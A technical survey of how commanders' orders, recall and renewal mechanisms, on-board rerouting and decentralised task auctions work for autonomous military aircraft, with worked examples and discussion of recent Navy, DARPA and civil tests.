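On 11 September 2001, Lieutenant Colonel Marshall Webb was on the American east coast with seven MH-53 helicopters. According to the U.S. Air Force, the crews operated for the next week on a verbal order, "go help Americans". They flew rescue and medical teams to the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, worked with the Federal Emergency Management Agency's search teams, and never asked headquarters for more guidance.

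The crews had to supply nearly everything else themselves. They understood that "help" meant rescue, that dust thick enough to ground police helicopters was a risk worth taking, and presumably that they should rescue people of any nationality. Software can draw only on what its makers or planners encoded and what it learned in training. A current language model would probably guess sensibly what the three words meant, but the guess is hard to check in advance, and headquarters cannot ask about it once the aircraft stops communicating.

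Suppose a commander wants a photograph of a bridge because troops must cross the river that afternoon. If the bridge has collapsed, a human crew that knows about the crossing will look for another place to cross nearby. An autonomous aircraft whose only goal is "photograph the bridge" will photograph the wreckage and return. To make it search as the crew would, planners have to add the purpose as a further goal, such as "find any usable crossing within 10 km".

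Software that works this way conflicts with U.S. Air Force doctrine. The Air Force criticises recent operations for treating delegation as a contract of the form "if this, then you can do that", because modern war produces situations that nobody listed. It wants commanders to state what subordinates must and must not do, and to leave the rest to their judgment. Planners can give software the same latitude, but they then rely on judgment that has been tested much less than a pilot's.

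The U.S. Air Force recommends that human subordinates confirm receipt of an order and explain it back to the commander, which is called a back-brief. It admits that it had no mechanism for preventing misunderstandings of delegated authority. The nearest equivalent for software is to run the order in simulation before take-off, with the bridge missing in some runs, and see what the aircraft does.

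### What the order contains

A machine-readable order turns intent into fields that software can check. A usable one needs at least these:

- **Ranked goals.** A strict ranking can have odd results, because software will sacrifice any amount of the second goal for a trivial gain on the first. Planners can avoid this by setting a level at which each goal counts as achieved, such as one sharp photograph.
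- **Area and time limits.** In a demonstration that the manufacturer paid for, described in General Atomics' *GA-ASI Makes Another Autonomous Aerial Intercept in Company-Funded Demo with MQ-20 Avenger*, operators assigned "keep-in" and "keep-out" zones, and the uncrewed jet respected them throughout.
- **Acceptable risk**, usually a maximum chance of losing the aircraft.
- **Fuel reserve**, the amount that must remain at landing.
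- **Delegated authorities**, each with its conditions.
- **An expiry time**, with an action to take when it passes. Without that action, the aircraft would have nothing it was allowed to do.

The risk limit is easy to get wrong. If a flight has n legs and leg i carries a chance $p_i$ of losing the aircraft, the risk for the whole flight is:

$$P(\text{loss}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

If the risk limit is 5 per cent and each leg carries a 2 per cent risk, two legs are acceptable, but three bring the total to 5.9 per cent. Software that adds one leg at a time and counts only the risk still ahead would accept every leg. After ten legs the total would be 18 per cent, although no single decision had broken the limit. The order therefore has to state that the limit covers the whole flight, and the software has to keep a running total.

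### The Navy's planning demonstration

On 10 September 2026 the US Navy tested a system for producing such orders, called Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP). Planners enter each aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limitations in the Navy's ordinary planning software, and CAMP translates these into a form that the autonomy software can use, according to AVweb's *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (2026). The test was part of the Gray Flag exercise at the Point Mugu range in California, where a General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger stood in for a future combat aircraft. Navy staff built a plan, shared it with the aircraft and watched it carry out the instructions, as Ceder (2026) reported for Military Times.

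The manufacturer's press release, *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning* (Seapower Magazine, 2026), makes the bolder claim that the software understood commander's intent and used its own judgment to adapt the plan in real time. It also says the software received mission objectives, constraints and threat information as structured data. Adapting a plan within those fields is useful, but it is a narrower skill than inferring a purpose that nobody entered. Some of the participants were simulated, and neither account reports how often the software's changes matched what a commander would have wanted.

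Besides routes and timings, the project is meant to cover settings for rules of engagement and "AI decision thresholds", according to General Atomics' contract announcement, *GA-ASI Selected by U.S. Navy PMA-281 for Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning* (2026). Such a threshold could be the confidence level required before software acts on an identification. Rules of engagement govern when forces may shoot, and law and policy limit how much of that decision anyone may delegate.

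CAMP relies on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of standard interfaces between planning tools, autonomy software and aircraft. The Navy had already used these interfaces in a test the previous December, according to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*. A simulated F/A-18 fighter directed two BQM-177A target drones, flown by Shield AI's Hivemind software, as they defended patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft. The aircraft and the autonomy software differed from those in the September test.

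A shared format reduces the number of translators engineers have to build. Without one, connecting three planning tools to five types of aircraft would need 15 translators, one for each combination of tool and aircraft type. With one, it would need eight, one for each tool and each aircraft type, and a new aircraft type would add one more instead of three.

Two companies' software may interpret the same format differently. If a planner draws a keep-out zone and leaves the upper height blank, one company's software might treat the zone as having no upper limit, while another's might treat it as having no height. A mistake in the planning tool could also affect every type of aircraft at once, rather than only one as it would have before the standard.

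### Planning when headquarters is cut off

Headquarters can lose its links too. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, addressed this problem through its Resilient Synchronized Planning and Assessment for the Contested Environment (RSPACE) programme, while another DARPA programme, CODE, worked on how aircraft coordinate with each other. *DARPA taps BAE for autonomous air mission planning software* (Feller, 2019) quotes DARPA's aim of letting small, dispersed staffs respond effectively to events when communications are limited. American Security Today's article of the same title says the tools were to work from the commander's intent.

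DARPA's RSPACE planning system was a response to a weakness in the air operations centre, the headquarters that plans a theatre's air war with as many as a couple of thousand people. In AFCEA's *DARPA Offers Advanced Planning System to the Air Force*, Craig Lawrence, who managed the programme, says Air Force leaders commonly worried that these centres were a single point of failure. RSPACE would let staffs at several sites divide the planning by region or by function, with one site planning strikes, for example, and another the refuelling aircraft. When links were poor, it would send the data for the most critical missions first.

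A monitoring tool from BAE Systems projected each aircraft's expected position, fuel and weapons from the plan, then corrected the projection with reports from data links. A silent aircraft sends no reports, so its projection depends on the order alone. Headquarters has to allow for every route the order lets the software choose, so giving the aircraft more freedom makes the estimate of its position less precise.

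The planners who worked with DARPA disliked tools that produced a finished plan automatically, and Lawrence's team tried to keep the plan understandable to the people directing it. Lawrence also said that the Air Force would have to rewrite its guidance on who is responsible for what before it could plan this way. AFCEA's account describes a system still under evaluation, so it is better evidence of the tools' purpose than of their performance.

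### An invented order

Suppose an uncrewed, unarmed aircraft must photograph two bridges, and the eastern one has priority. It takes off at 12:00 and stays silent from 13:00 to 15:00. It must remain inside a marked area, keep the risk of loss for the whole flight under 5 per cent and land with 40 minutes of fuel left.

| Decision | Who may take it in contact | Who may take it out of contact | Expiry |
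|---|---|---|---|
| Change the route inside the marked area | Autonomy software | Autonomy software | 15:00 |
| Photograph the western bridge first | Crew | Autonomy software, if it can still reach both bridges by 14:30 | 14:30 |
| Skip a bridge | Crew | Autonomy software, if going there would break the fuel or risk limit | 15:00 |
| Use a corridor north of the marked area | Headquarters | Autonomy software, if storms block every other route | 14:00 |
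| Photograph a different site | Headquarters | Nobody | None |
| End the mission and fly home | Headquarters or crew | Autonomy software, on a valid recall or on reaching a limit | Never |

If a corridor closes at 14:00 because other aircraft need the airspace, and crossing it takes ten minutes, the order must state whether the aircraft may enter at 13:55 or must be out by 14:00. A human pilot aware of the other aircraft would know to be out by 14:00 without being told.

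The table treats contact as a single condition, but a crew can lose contact with headquarters while still controlling its aircraft. A fuller order would add a column for that case and might let the crew decide about the corridor. If the crew is aboard, most entries that name the software could name the crew instead.

An opponent can also jam the link to move every decision in the table to the next column, even without knowing what the order contains. Planners should therefore be wary of giving the software powers that an enemy would want it to have when out of contact. Here the enemy might gain something by forcing the aircraft into the corridor, but cannot make it photograph a decoy somewhere else.

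### Recalling a silent aircraft

Headquarters learns at 13:20 that a ceasefire will begin at 14:00 and ban flights over the bridges. It cancels the mission, but the aircraft will not transmit for another 100 minutes.

One remedy is a broadcast that the aircraft receives without replying. If each broadcast has an 80 per cent chance of arriving and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of three arrives is 99.2 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the receiver is broken or jammed throughout, that falls to 89 per cent, and no number of repeats will raise it above 90. Headquarters also has to keep transmitting, which can reveal its transmitter's location.

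If an aircraft accepts cancellations by radio, an enemy can try to forge them. The standard defence is an authentication code, a short string calculated from the message and a secret key. The aircraft repeats the calculation and ignores any message whose code does not match. With a 32-bit code, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. The message also needs a mission number and a time, or an enemy could record Monday's genuine recall and replay it on Tuesday. Each aircraft should have its own key, so that an enemy who recovers one from wreckage cannot use it to recall the others.

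Scheduled listening times reduce the exposure of headquarters. If the aircraft listens at 13:30, 14:00 and 14:30, headquarters transmits only then, and planners can arrange for the aircraft to be high, clear of mountains and pointing its antenna the right way. However, messages have to wait for the next listening time. The 13:20 cancellation waits only ten minutes, but if the news had come at 13:31 it would have waited 29, long enough for an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second to cover about 350 km. An enemy who learns the schedule needs to jam for only a few minutes an hour. The clocks at both ends also have to agree.

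Headquarters can instead make authorities lapse unless it renews them. It broadcasts a renewal at each of the three times, and stops doing so to cancel the mission. The great advantage over ordinary broadcasts is that headquarters needs no acknowledgement to know that the aircraft has turned back. It can be certain once enough renewal times have passed, provided the software and its clock work and nobody has forged a renewal.

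Requiring renewals causes some needless aborts. If each renewal has an 80 per cent chance of arriving and one miss ends the mission, 49 per cent of flights that nobody cancelled will turn back. Requiring two misses in a row lowers the figure to 7 per cent, but a cancellation can then take up to an hour to work. Requiring three lowers it to under 1 per cent, but the delay can reach an hour and a half.

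Jamming now has the same effect as a forged cancellation, and the jammer needs no secret key. Unless another site can also send renewals, destroying headquarters would cancel the mission of every aircraft waiting for one, which brings back the single point of failure that RSPACE was meant to remove. Forged or replayed renewals are more dangerous than missing ones because they would keep a cancelled mission going, so renewals need the same authentication as recalls.

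Planners can limit the damage by requiring renewal only for permissions that would be dangerous to leave in place. In the hypothetical order, permission to fly over the bridges could lapse, but permission to choose a route home would not expire. Under the two-miss rule, stopping renewals at 13:20 would turn the aircraft back at 14:00, just as the ceasefire began and possibly while it was still over the bridges. Headquarters would do better to broadcast the cancellation immediately and rely on the lapse only if no broadcast gets through.

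## On-board rerouting and adaptation

An order like the one for the two bridges specifies what the autonomy software may change. The software still has to detect that its plan has gone wrong, find other routes and choose one, possibly without contacting anyone. Most published planners do this by repeating a short cycle during the flight. The mathematics is fairly standard, but a few settings determine how much risk the aircraft takes.

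### One replanning cycle

For an uncrewed aircraft keeping radio silence, the rerouting cycle starts with new information, which can come from a broadcast reporting a storm across its route, from its own sensors or from a fault on board. Faults need some diagnosis first, since a falling fuel reading could mean a leak or a broken gauge. *Design Considerations for a Variable Autonomy Executive for UAS in the NAS*, by Lowry, Bajwa and colleagues, describes NASA software that can switch equipment between modes to tell similar faults apart. The software then projects the effect on the rest of the plan and looks for alternatives only if the plan no longer works.

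The software next updates its stored picture, which holds the terrain, weather, closed airspace and known threats along with the aircraft's own position and fuel. Then it has to decide whether the change justifies a new plan. *MMH-Planner* (2026), a planner for small drones, uses "lazy" replanning, which runs only when necessary and saves computing power. A planner can also adjust how often it checks. In *Decentralized Multi-UAV Routing in the Presence of Disturbances* (2018), the time until the next plan is

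$$\tau = \alpha\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{r}\right)$$

where α is the shortest interval allowed, β is a tuning constant and r measures how easily another option could turn out to be the best one. If α is 10 seconds and β is 1, the planner waits 110 seconds when r is 0.1, but only 20 seconds when r is 1 and the two options are indistinguishable.

If a new plan is justified, the software generates candidate routes, discards those that break a limit, scores the rest and picks the best. It rarely commits to the whole route. *Adaptive Long-range UAV Flight Planning using Monte Carlo Search Trees* (Dong, Kernot and Liao-McPherson, 2026) describes a planner for long-range drones that produces a full list of waypoints, but the aircraft flies only to the first and then plans again. On the way, the software keeps improving the existing plan. If the forecast changes or the aircraft strays too far, the software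 discards the old search and starts a new one from the aircraft's current position.

Flying around the storm doesn't change the mission's goals. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a tactical response, and they call a response strategic when the software drops, adds or reorders goals. They found plenty of research on routes and trajectories but very little on how a single aircraft should decide which task to give up. In the bridge order, skipping a bridge is a strategic decision, and tying it to fuel and risk limits made it manageable.

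### Searching a map of costs

Route planners usually divide the map into cells and assign a penalty to each step between neighbouring cells. Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic method, repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest total penalty until one reaches the destination. A\* (pronounced "A star") adds an estimate of the remaining penalty, often based on straight-line distance, so that it spends less time on routes leading the wrong way. As long as the estimate is never too high, A\* finds the route with the lowest total penalty on the map, though this may not be the best route in reality if the map is wrong.

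The probability of surviving a route is the product of the probabilities of surviving each cell, but route planners minimize a sum. They therefore assign each cell a weight of −ln(1 − risk), since taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For small risks, this weight is almost the same as the risk itself.

A fuel or time limit makes the search much harder. The safest route to a cell may leave too little fuel to get home, so the software has to store several partial routes to the same cell, and their number can grow very quickly. *APULSE* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) addresses this problem for an army ground vehicle that must cross dangerous terrain within a time limit. It groups partial routes into narrow intervals of arrival time and keeps only the safest in each. On a map of 46,655 cells, it found the best possible route in 25 of 26 tests and came within 0.0025 per cent of the lowest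 risk in the other. A laptop took 1.2 seconds to plan the longest journey with a tight time limit, but 50 seconds with a loose one, because far more routes were possible. An aircraft flying at 200 metres a second would cover 10 km in 50 seconds, so its planner would have to start from where the aircraft will be when planning finishes, or use a coarser map.

A learned policy is a neural network, trained on a very large number of flights, usually simulated, that produces the next action directly from the current picture instead of comparing routes. Its computing time is short and hardly varies, and it can pick up patterns that nobody knows how to write into a route-scoring formula. The designers still have to specify what counts as good during training. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) uses two familiar terms, path length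 and closeness to threats.

The two methods differ most when someone wants to change or check the behaviour. With graph search, planners can raise the penalty for danger and rerun the search to see the new route. A network trained with one penalty generally needs retraining to use another, unless the penalty was among its inputs. It can also behave oddly in situations unlike its training, and it produces no list of rejected routes to inspect. Dong and colleagues call learned policies fast but generally unreliable and hard to interpret. That verdict looks too sweeping for manoeuvring, since they were promoting a rival method and learned policies have since flown real fighters. It is more persuasive for long routes, where a bad choice may take an hour to show. Designers can also combine the methods by having a network propose routes, conventional software score them, and a run-time monitor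 enforce the safety limits.

### Scoring the routes

A textbook score combines distance and danger in one number, and the lowest score wins:

$$\text{score} = \text{length} + w \times (-\ln(\text{survival probability}))$$

The weight w converts danger into kilometres. In the invented case below, the aircraft can choose between three routes.

| Route | Length | Risks | Survival | Score if w = 1,000 km | Score if w = 3,000 km |
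|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 km | Two of 4% | 92.2% | 482 | 645 |
| B | 520 km | One of 2% | 98% | 540 | 581 |
| C | 700 km | None | 100% | Discarded | Discarded |

Route C would leave the aircraft with less than its fuel reserve, so the software discards it before scoring. If the software treated the reserve as another term in the score instead of a limit, a large enough w would lead it to choose C, and the aircraft might run out of fuel while avoiding a 2 per cent risk.

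Between the other two, A wins while w is below about 1,950 km, and B wins above it. The crossover is the extra distance divided by the difference in the logarithms:

$$w = \frac{520 - 400}{0.0816 - 0.0202} \approx 1{,}950 \text{ km}$$

At that value, avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth a detour of about 20 km. Over a hundred flights, route A would lose about eight aircraft and route B two, but at 200 metres a second, each flight on route B would arrive ten minutes later. A commander might accept route A for an uncrewed aircraft carrying blood to a field hospital, and refuse it for a routine survey or for any aircraft with a crew aboard. Choosing w is a command judgement about what the mission is worth, and engineers cannot work it out from the aircraft's design. Someone has to make that judgement before take-off, although w looks like any other technical setting in the software.

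A route's sensible appearance is risky because it can hide an error. Suppose a commander approves a weight w of 1,500 km, which selects route A. A software update then switches the map to nautical miles, but nobody converts the weight. It now amounts to about 2,780 km, so the aircraft takes route B. No component has failed, and the route looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know what the commander approved.

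A limit can also exclude a route regardless of the weight, w. The bridge order capped the risk of loss for the whole flight at 5 per cent, so the software would discard route A, which has a 7.8 per cent risk.

A weighted score can also miss a good compromise. Suppose there is a fourth route, 470 km long with a 5 per cent risk. It is safer than A and shorter than B, and many people would choose it, but it doesn't have the lowest score at any value of w. A search for the safest route under 480 km would find it. Soares and Grilo's program works this way, and it also presents the choice in terms a commander can recognise. In one of their scenarios, the vehicle had a 2.3 per cent chance of survival with a 30-minute limit and a 12.1 per cent chance with a 40-minute limit, both low enough that a commander would probably question whether the journey was necessary.

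Route length is only a proxy for time and fuel. Dong and colleagues simulated a medical delivery between two Canadian hospitals to compare their planner, which accounts for wind and climbing, with one that looks for the shortest path. In one wind pattern, their route was 20 per cent longer, but the drone arrived with 80.7 per cent of its energy left instead of 74.6 per cent. Nagarajan and colleagues would also consider landing sites: if two plans achieve the same goals, they would prefer the one that keeps an extra site within reach.

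Some planners change the weights in flight. *MOAR Planner* (Petit and Lussier Desbiens, 2026) describes one for a drone that inspects power lines. It gives safety more weight when the wind is gusty or the radio link or satellite navigation signal is weak, and gives time more weight when the battery is low. If the weights start equal and the link fails completely, safety counts for about 1.7 times as much as time. That is reasonable for inspecting power lines, but a military aircraft with the same rule would treat planned radio silence as a fault and become more cautious than its commander wanted. Jamming could also make it too cautious. Choosing the rule that adjusts w is a judgement too, so the rule needs a commander's approval as much as w itself does.

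### Switching back and forth

Near the crossover, small changes can reverse the choice. With w at 2,000 km, route B scores 560 and route A 563, so the aircraft takes B. If a new report raises the estimated risk on B from 2 to 2.5 per cent, B's score rises to 571 and the aircraft switches to A. If the next report lowers the estimate to 2 per cent, it switches back. An aircraft that changes course after every such report uses extra fuel and may end up worse off than if it had stayed on either route.

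The power-line planner behaves similarly. When Petit and Lussier Desbiens raised the simulated wind risk from zero to one, the route switched abruptly at around 0.5 from a near-shortest path to one that kept well away from obstacles. A wind risk that fluctuates around 0.5 could make such a planner alternate between the two routes.

The standard remedy is to add a penalty for switching. With a 30 km penalty, the aircraft stays on B until A is better by more than 30 km, and the reports in the example no longer make it change route. The penalty should at least match the real disadvantage of turning, plus a small margin for noise in the estimates. A large penalty keeps the aircraft on its current route even when another is clearly better. With w at 2,000 km, a 30 km penalty means tolerating about 1.5 percentage points of avoidable risk, so choosing the penalty also involves a judgement about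 danger. The penalty should never keep an aircraft on a route that now breaks a limit.

### Old information

Under radio silence or jamming, some of the aircraft's stored information may go uncorrected for hours. A mobile threat that can travel at 30 km/h is within 10 km of its reported position after 20 minutes, but after two hours it could be anywhere within 60 km, an area 36 times as large. Software that remains equally confident in the original position will route the aircraft around ground that may be empty and through the surrounding area, where the threat may now be. As the report ages, the software should usually lower the risk it assigns to the old position and raise the risk around it.

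For risks attached to a route, a simple rule moves each estimate towards a background level as the report gets older:

$$p(t) = p_{\text{background}} + (p_{\text{report}} - p_{\text{background}})\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here t is the age of the report, and τ is roughly how long such a report stays useful, which might be days for a fixed site and minutes for a thunderstorm. Suppose the background risk is 6 per cent, τ is an hour and w is 2,500 km. With fresh reports on both routes, B scores 571 and A 604. If the report on B is an hour old while those on A are new, B's risk rises from 2 to about 4.5 per cent and its score to 636, so A becomes the better choice. If all the reports are an hour old, A's risks rise as well, its score reaches 670 and B is again the better choice. In this example, old reports do little harm when those on both routes are equally old. The error arises when the software compares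 an old report with a new one as though both were fresh, as it will if it stores the risk without the time of the report.

Choosing the route with the best score adds another bias. Suppose ten routes all carry a true risk of 3 per cent, and each estimate is equally likely to be one percentage point too high or too low. The software will almost certainly estimate the risk of at least one route at 2 per cent and choose it. The more routes it compares, the more likely it is to choose one because of an error, so planners should expect the chosen route to be somewhat more dangerous than estimated.

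Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026), in *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, a study for the US Army Corps of Engineers, measured how map errors affect the number of vehicles a mission needs. In their simulation, vehicles that cannot communicate each survey a whole area, and at least one must bring the results home with 99 per cent probability. With the original map, four vehicles were enough. The researchers then made ten altered maps by randomly changing the risk in each cell by up to two percentage points. Six of the maps needed five vehicles and four needed six. Part of the increase occurred because no cell's risk could fall below 0.1 per cent, the lowest value on the original map, so the safest cells could only become more dangerous. The maps also stayed the same throughout each mission, which the researchers list among the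 things to improve.

Planners can include uncertainty in the route calculation. *Path Planning with Uncertainty for Aircraft Under Threat of Detection* (Costley, Droge and colleagues, 2022) treats a radar's position and characteristics as uncertain and adjusts the route until the detection risk, after allowing for its variability, stays below a threshold. The method also calculates how much each source of uncertainty contributes, so a planner can see which information is most worth updating.

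Lowry and colleagues explain that American controllers tell civil pilots what to expect later, such as a climb to 5,000 feet ten minutes after departure. Pilots don't act on this while the radio works, but if it fails, they treat it as an instruction. Both sides then know what the aircraft will do, because they agreed beforehand which earlier information the pilot would follow.

### Whether to break silence

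An aircraft keeping radio silence can sometimes break it to request new information. When planning, its software can consider sending a request as an option, weighing the risk of detection against the possibility of a better route. It can make this comparison even when a person has to approve the transmission.

Take the aircraft with fresh reports on route A and an hour-old report on route B, and keep w at 2,500 km. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that B's risk is still 2 per cent and a 30 per cent chance that it has risen to 10 per cent. Without asking, the aircraft takes A, with a score of 604. If it asks and learns that B is still at 2 per cent, it takes B, with a score of 571, and saves about 34 km. If it learns that B has become dangerous, it takes A as before and saves nothing. There is also a chance that no answer arrives, so suppose a reply gets through 80 per cent of the time:

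$$\text{expected gain} = 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 34 \approx 19 \text{ km}$$

Suppose an opponent has a 5 per cent chance of detecting the transmission, and that detection raises the risk of losing the aircraft by 10 percentage points. Asking then adds 0.5 points of risk, equivalent to about 12.5 km at this weight, so the aircraft should ask. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the added risk is equivalent to 25 km and the aircraft should stay silent. Asking and staying silent are equally good at a detection chance of about 7.5 per cent.

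Information has no value in this calculation if it cannot change the decision. With w at 1,000 km, the aircraft would take A even if an update confirmed that B's risk was still 2 per cent, so there is no reason to request one. An update also has no value once the aircraft has passed the point where the routes divide. A planner that requests updates whenever its information is old will therefore transmit too often.

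The calculation scores a single aircraft, so it leaves out the risk that a transmission might expose other aircraft nearby or reveal that an operation is under way. It also leaves out the time and fuel used while waiting for the reply. The chance of detection is the least certain figure, because it depends on the positions and equipment of listeners, which may be unknown. If a plausible range for it runs from 2 to 20 per cent, the calculation cannot determine whether to transmit, and the sensible course is to follow the order's instructions on transmitting. A scheduled broadcast or a sensor that doesn't transmit may provide the same information at almost no risk.

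### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Most of the tests with useful numbers are civil, and many are simulations. Dong and colleagues simulated a 35 kg electric drone making a hospital delivery. Five minutes into the flight, it received a warning of a storm front moving at 90 km/h, the same as the drone's airspeed. The planner had to compute a new route before the drone reached its next waypoint. By 382 seconds it had discarded the old plan and found a safe diversion, and it improved the route in later cycles. The finished flight used only modestly more energy than the original plan. The test covered a single scenario and ran on a desktop processor. A planner on a fast jet would have much less time, because a 5 km leg that takes this drone 200 seconds would take only 25 seconds at 200 metres a second.

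*Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026) compared flights with and without replanning, using a simulated drone that had to meet a ground vehicle before its battery ran low. The simulation included gusts and navigation errors, and the drone flew 15 per cent slower than the plan assumed. The drone broke its energy margin 83.33 per cent of the time without replanning and 20 per cent of the time with it. The fixed plans had little chance of success at the reduced speed. In one scenario, a flight planned to take 88 seconds took about 104, when the drone had only about 90 seconds to complete it. This is good evidence that replanning helps when a plan has almost no slack, although one failure in five would still be far too many for an expensive aircraft.

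*PRO-SPECT* (2026) simulated ten missions in wind, with its planner set to keep the risk of a tour exceeding its allowed time to at most 10 per cent. A tour ran over in one mission, which matches the target, but with only ten trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent. The result on speed is better supported, since the drone spent less than 1 per cent of the mission waiting for computation.

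*Integrated Exploration-Aware UAV Route Optimization and Path Planning* (2026) is more directly relevant to outdated maps. It compared four ways for a drone to fly between assigned points while mapping risks: a straight line, a back-and-forth sweep, a path optimised before take-off and a path that the software kept revising. The continually revised path mapped the risks best, because the drone could turn towards dangers that earlier reports had misplaced or missed. A military aircraft, however, may need to avoid approaching such dangers.

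Real flights of such planners have been slower and closer to the ground. Petit and Lussier Desbiens tested their planner on a power-line drone, whose small on-board computer calculated a route in 9 milliseconds. The drone covered 17.7 metres in 36.2 seconds and stayed at least 1.8 metres from obstacles, close to what the software had predicted. *MMH-Planner* also includes outdoor flights around obstacles with a small quadcopter. These flights show that the planners can run on board, but they provide little evidence of how the planners would perform on hour-long routes through uncertain danger.

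Military tests have used much faster aircraft but mostly examined other skills. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in flight. Smith (2026) reports in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that a test pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that by September, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and that combat at longer range was the next step. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that uncrewed wingmen running Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown in formation and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range.

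The test that came closest to radio silence involved the X-62A, another modified F-16. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that the aircraft had used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position against a T-38 training jet. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights with a safety pilot aboard and its radar silent, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. That account relies on Lockheed Martin, which made the software, and does not give the number of failed attempts. The aircraft updated its information about the target without transmitting, which is valuable for any planner under emissions control. But it was following one aircraft that it could sense, and did not have to choose between long routes from old reports.

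The US Navy's December 2025 test with two BQM-177A target drones came somewhat nearer to rerouting, since the drones had to respond to simulated enemies. A Navy official quoted in Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* called it the first time the service had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the operator's visual range. *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort* (Taylor, 2026) also relies on the Navy's statement. Neither article reports how many times the drones had to change their plans or compares their choices with a human pilot's. Tests of fighters and target drones are also weak evidence about tankers and transports, which manoeuvre less and whose diversions can leave other aircraft without fuel or troops without supplies.

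## Coordinating several aircraft with few messages

An aircraft that replans on its own can upset a plan that others depend on. If three aircraft are photographing six bridges and one changes its route without telling the rest, the group may photograph one bridge twice and miss another. A group needs a way to divide its tasks so that each gets done once, and to divide them again when circumstances change, while transmitting as little as possible.

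Suppose two aircraft, A and B, have two tasks, with these invented fuel costs:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 10 | 12 |
| Aircraft B | 15 | 11 |

Sending A to task 1 and B to task 2 costs 21 in total. The other way round costs 27.

### Leaders, auctions and inference

The simplest method is to have a leader. If A leads, B reports its two costs, and A compares the totals and orders B to task 2. The simulated F/A-18 was the leader in the US Navy's December 2025 test, when it assigned patrol areas to two drones. With four aircraft, the three followers each send a report and receive an order, which makes six messages. If a report is lost, the leader works from old figures, and if an order is lost, one aircraft stays on its old task while the others move to new ones. If each order has an independent 80 per cent chance of arriving, all three arrive only 51 per cent of the time.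 The plan also has to name a successor in case the leader drops out, because the remaining aircraft cannot choose one if they cannot communicate.

In an auction, each aircraft calculates what every task is worth to it and broadcasts its bids, and the highest bidder takes the task. No single aircraft has to collect data from all the others, but agreement usually takes several rounds of messages. If four aircraft each broadcast an 800-bit list of bids over a 2,400-bit-per-second link, one round takes about 1.3 seconds and five rounds take nearly seven. A lost bid can cause two aircraft to assign themselves the same task.

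The third method is inference, which researchers call implicit coordination. Every aircraft holds the same data about the whole group, runs the same calculation and carries out its own share of the answer. In the example, both aircraft calculate totals of 21 and 27, so A goes to task 1 and B to task 2 without either transmitting an assignment. The programs have to match even in how they break ties, or the aircraft could choose different but equally good plans and both go to the same place. The data come from a briefing before take-off or from reports of position, fuel and finished tasks. When a report goes missing, the aircraft carry on with different data and nothing alerts them to the difference.

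Johnson, Choi and colleagues note in *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions* that engineers typically prefer central planning when tasks require close collaboration. Central planning becomes impractical when links are slow, unreliable or absent, so most research on military groups concerns auctions and inference.

### An auction step by step

The best-known auction method for such groups is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, designed for fleets of autonomous vehicles. A bundle is the list of tasks that one aircraft currently intends to do. The algorithm works as follows:

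1. **Build.** Each aircraft starts with an empty bundle. It calculates how much each task would add to the value of its route, ignores those on which it knows of a higher bid, and adds the best of the rest. It repeats this until the bundle is full or it can win nothing more.
2. **Exchange.** It sends its neighbours a list with the highest bid it knows of for each task, and who made it.
3. **Resolve.** It compares the lists it receives with its own. If another aircraft has outbid it on a task, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would do the dropped one.
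4. **Repeat.** The aircraft go back to building, and stop when an exchange changes nothing.

Suppose each task in the example is worth 30, and a bid is that value minus the cost of doing the task. A bids 20 on task 1. Continuing from task 1 to task 2 has a cost of 16, so A bids 14 on task 2. B bids 19 on task 2 and then 11 on task 1. Both aircraft now claim both tasks, which is normal because they build their bundles without communicating. After one exchange, A drops task 2 and B drops task 1, because the other aircraft bid higher on it.

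If B's list never reaches A, A keeps both tasks, and both aircraft may visit task 2. That wastes fuel, but every task still gets done. But if A drops a task because B bid more, and B later drops it too, the task has no owner until news of B's change gets through.

Choi and colleagues proved that the aircraft always reach a conflict-free assignment under certain assumptions about scoring. One important assumption is that taking one task never makes another more valuable to the same aircraft. Real tasks often break this assumption, since an aircraft visiting one bridge can visit a second one nearby with little extra flying.

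Johnson and colleagues show how the auction can then cycle. In a numerical version of their example, each task alone is worth 10 to either aircraft, but 13 to an aircraft that is already doing the other task. A bids 10 on task 1 and then 13 on task 2, while B bids 10 on task 2 and then 13 on task 1. After they exchange bids, each has lost its first task, so it drops both. Neither can beat the 13 it has on record, so neither bids. They exchange empty lists, which clears the records, and the auction starts again.

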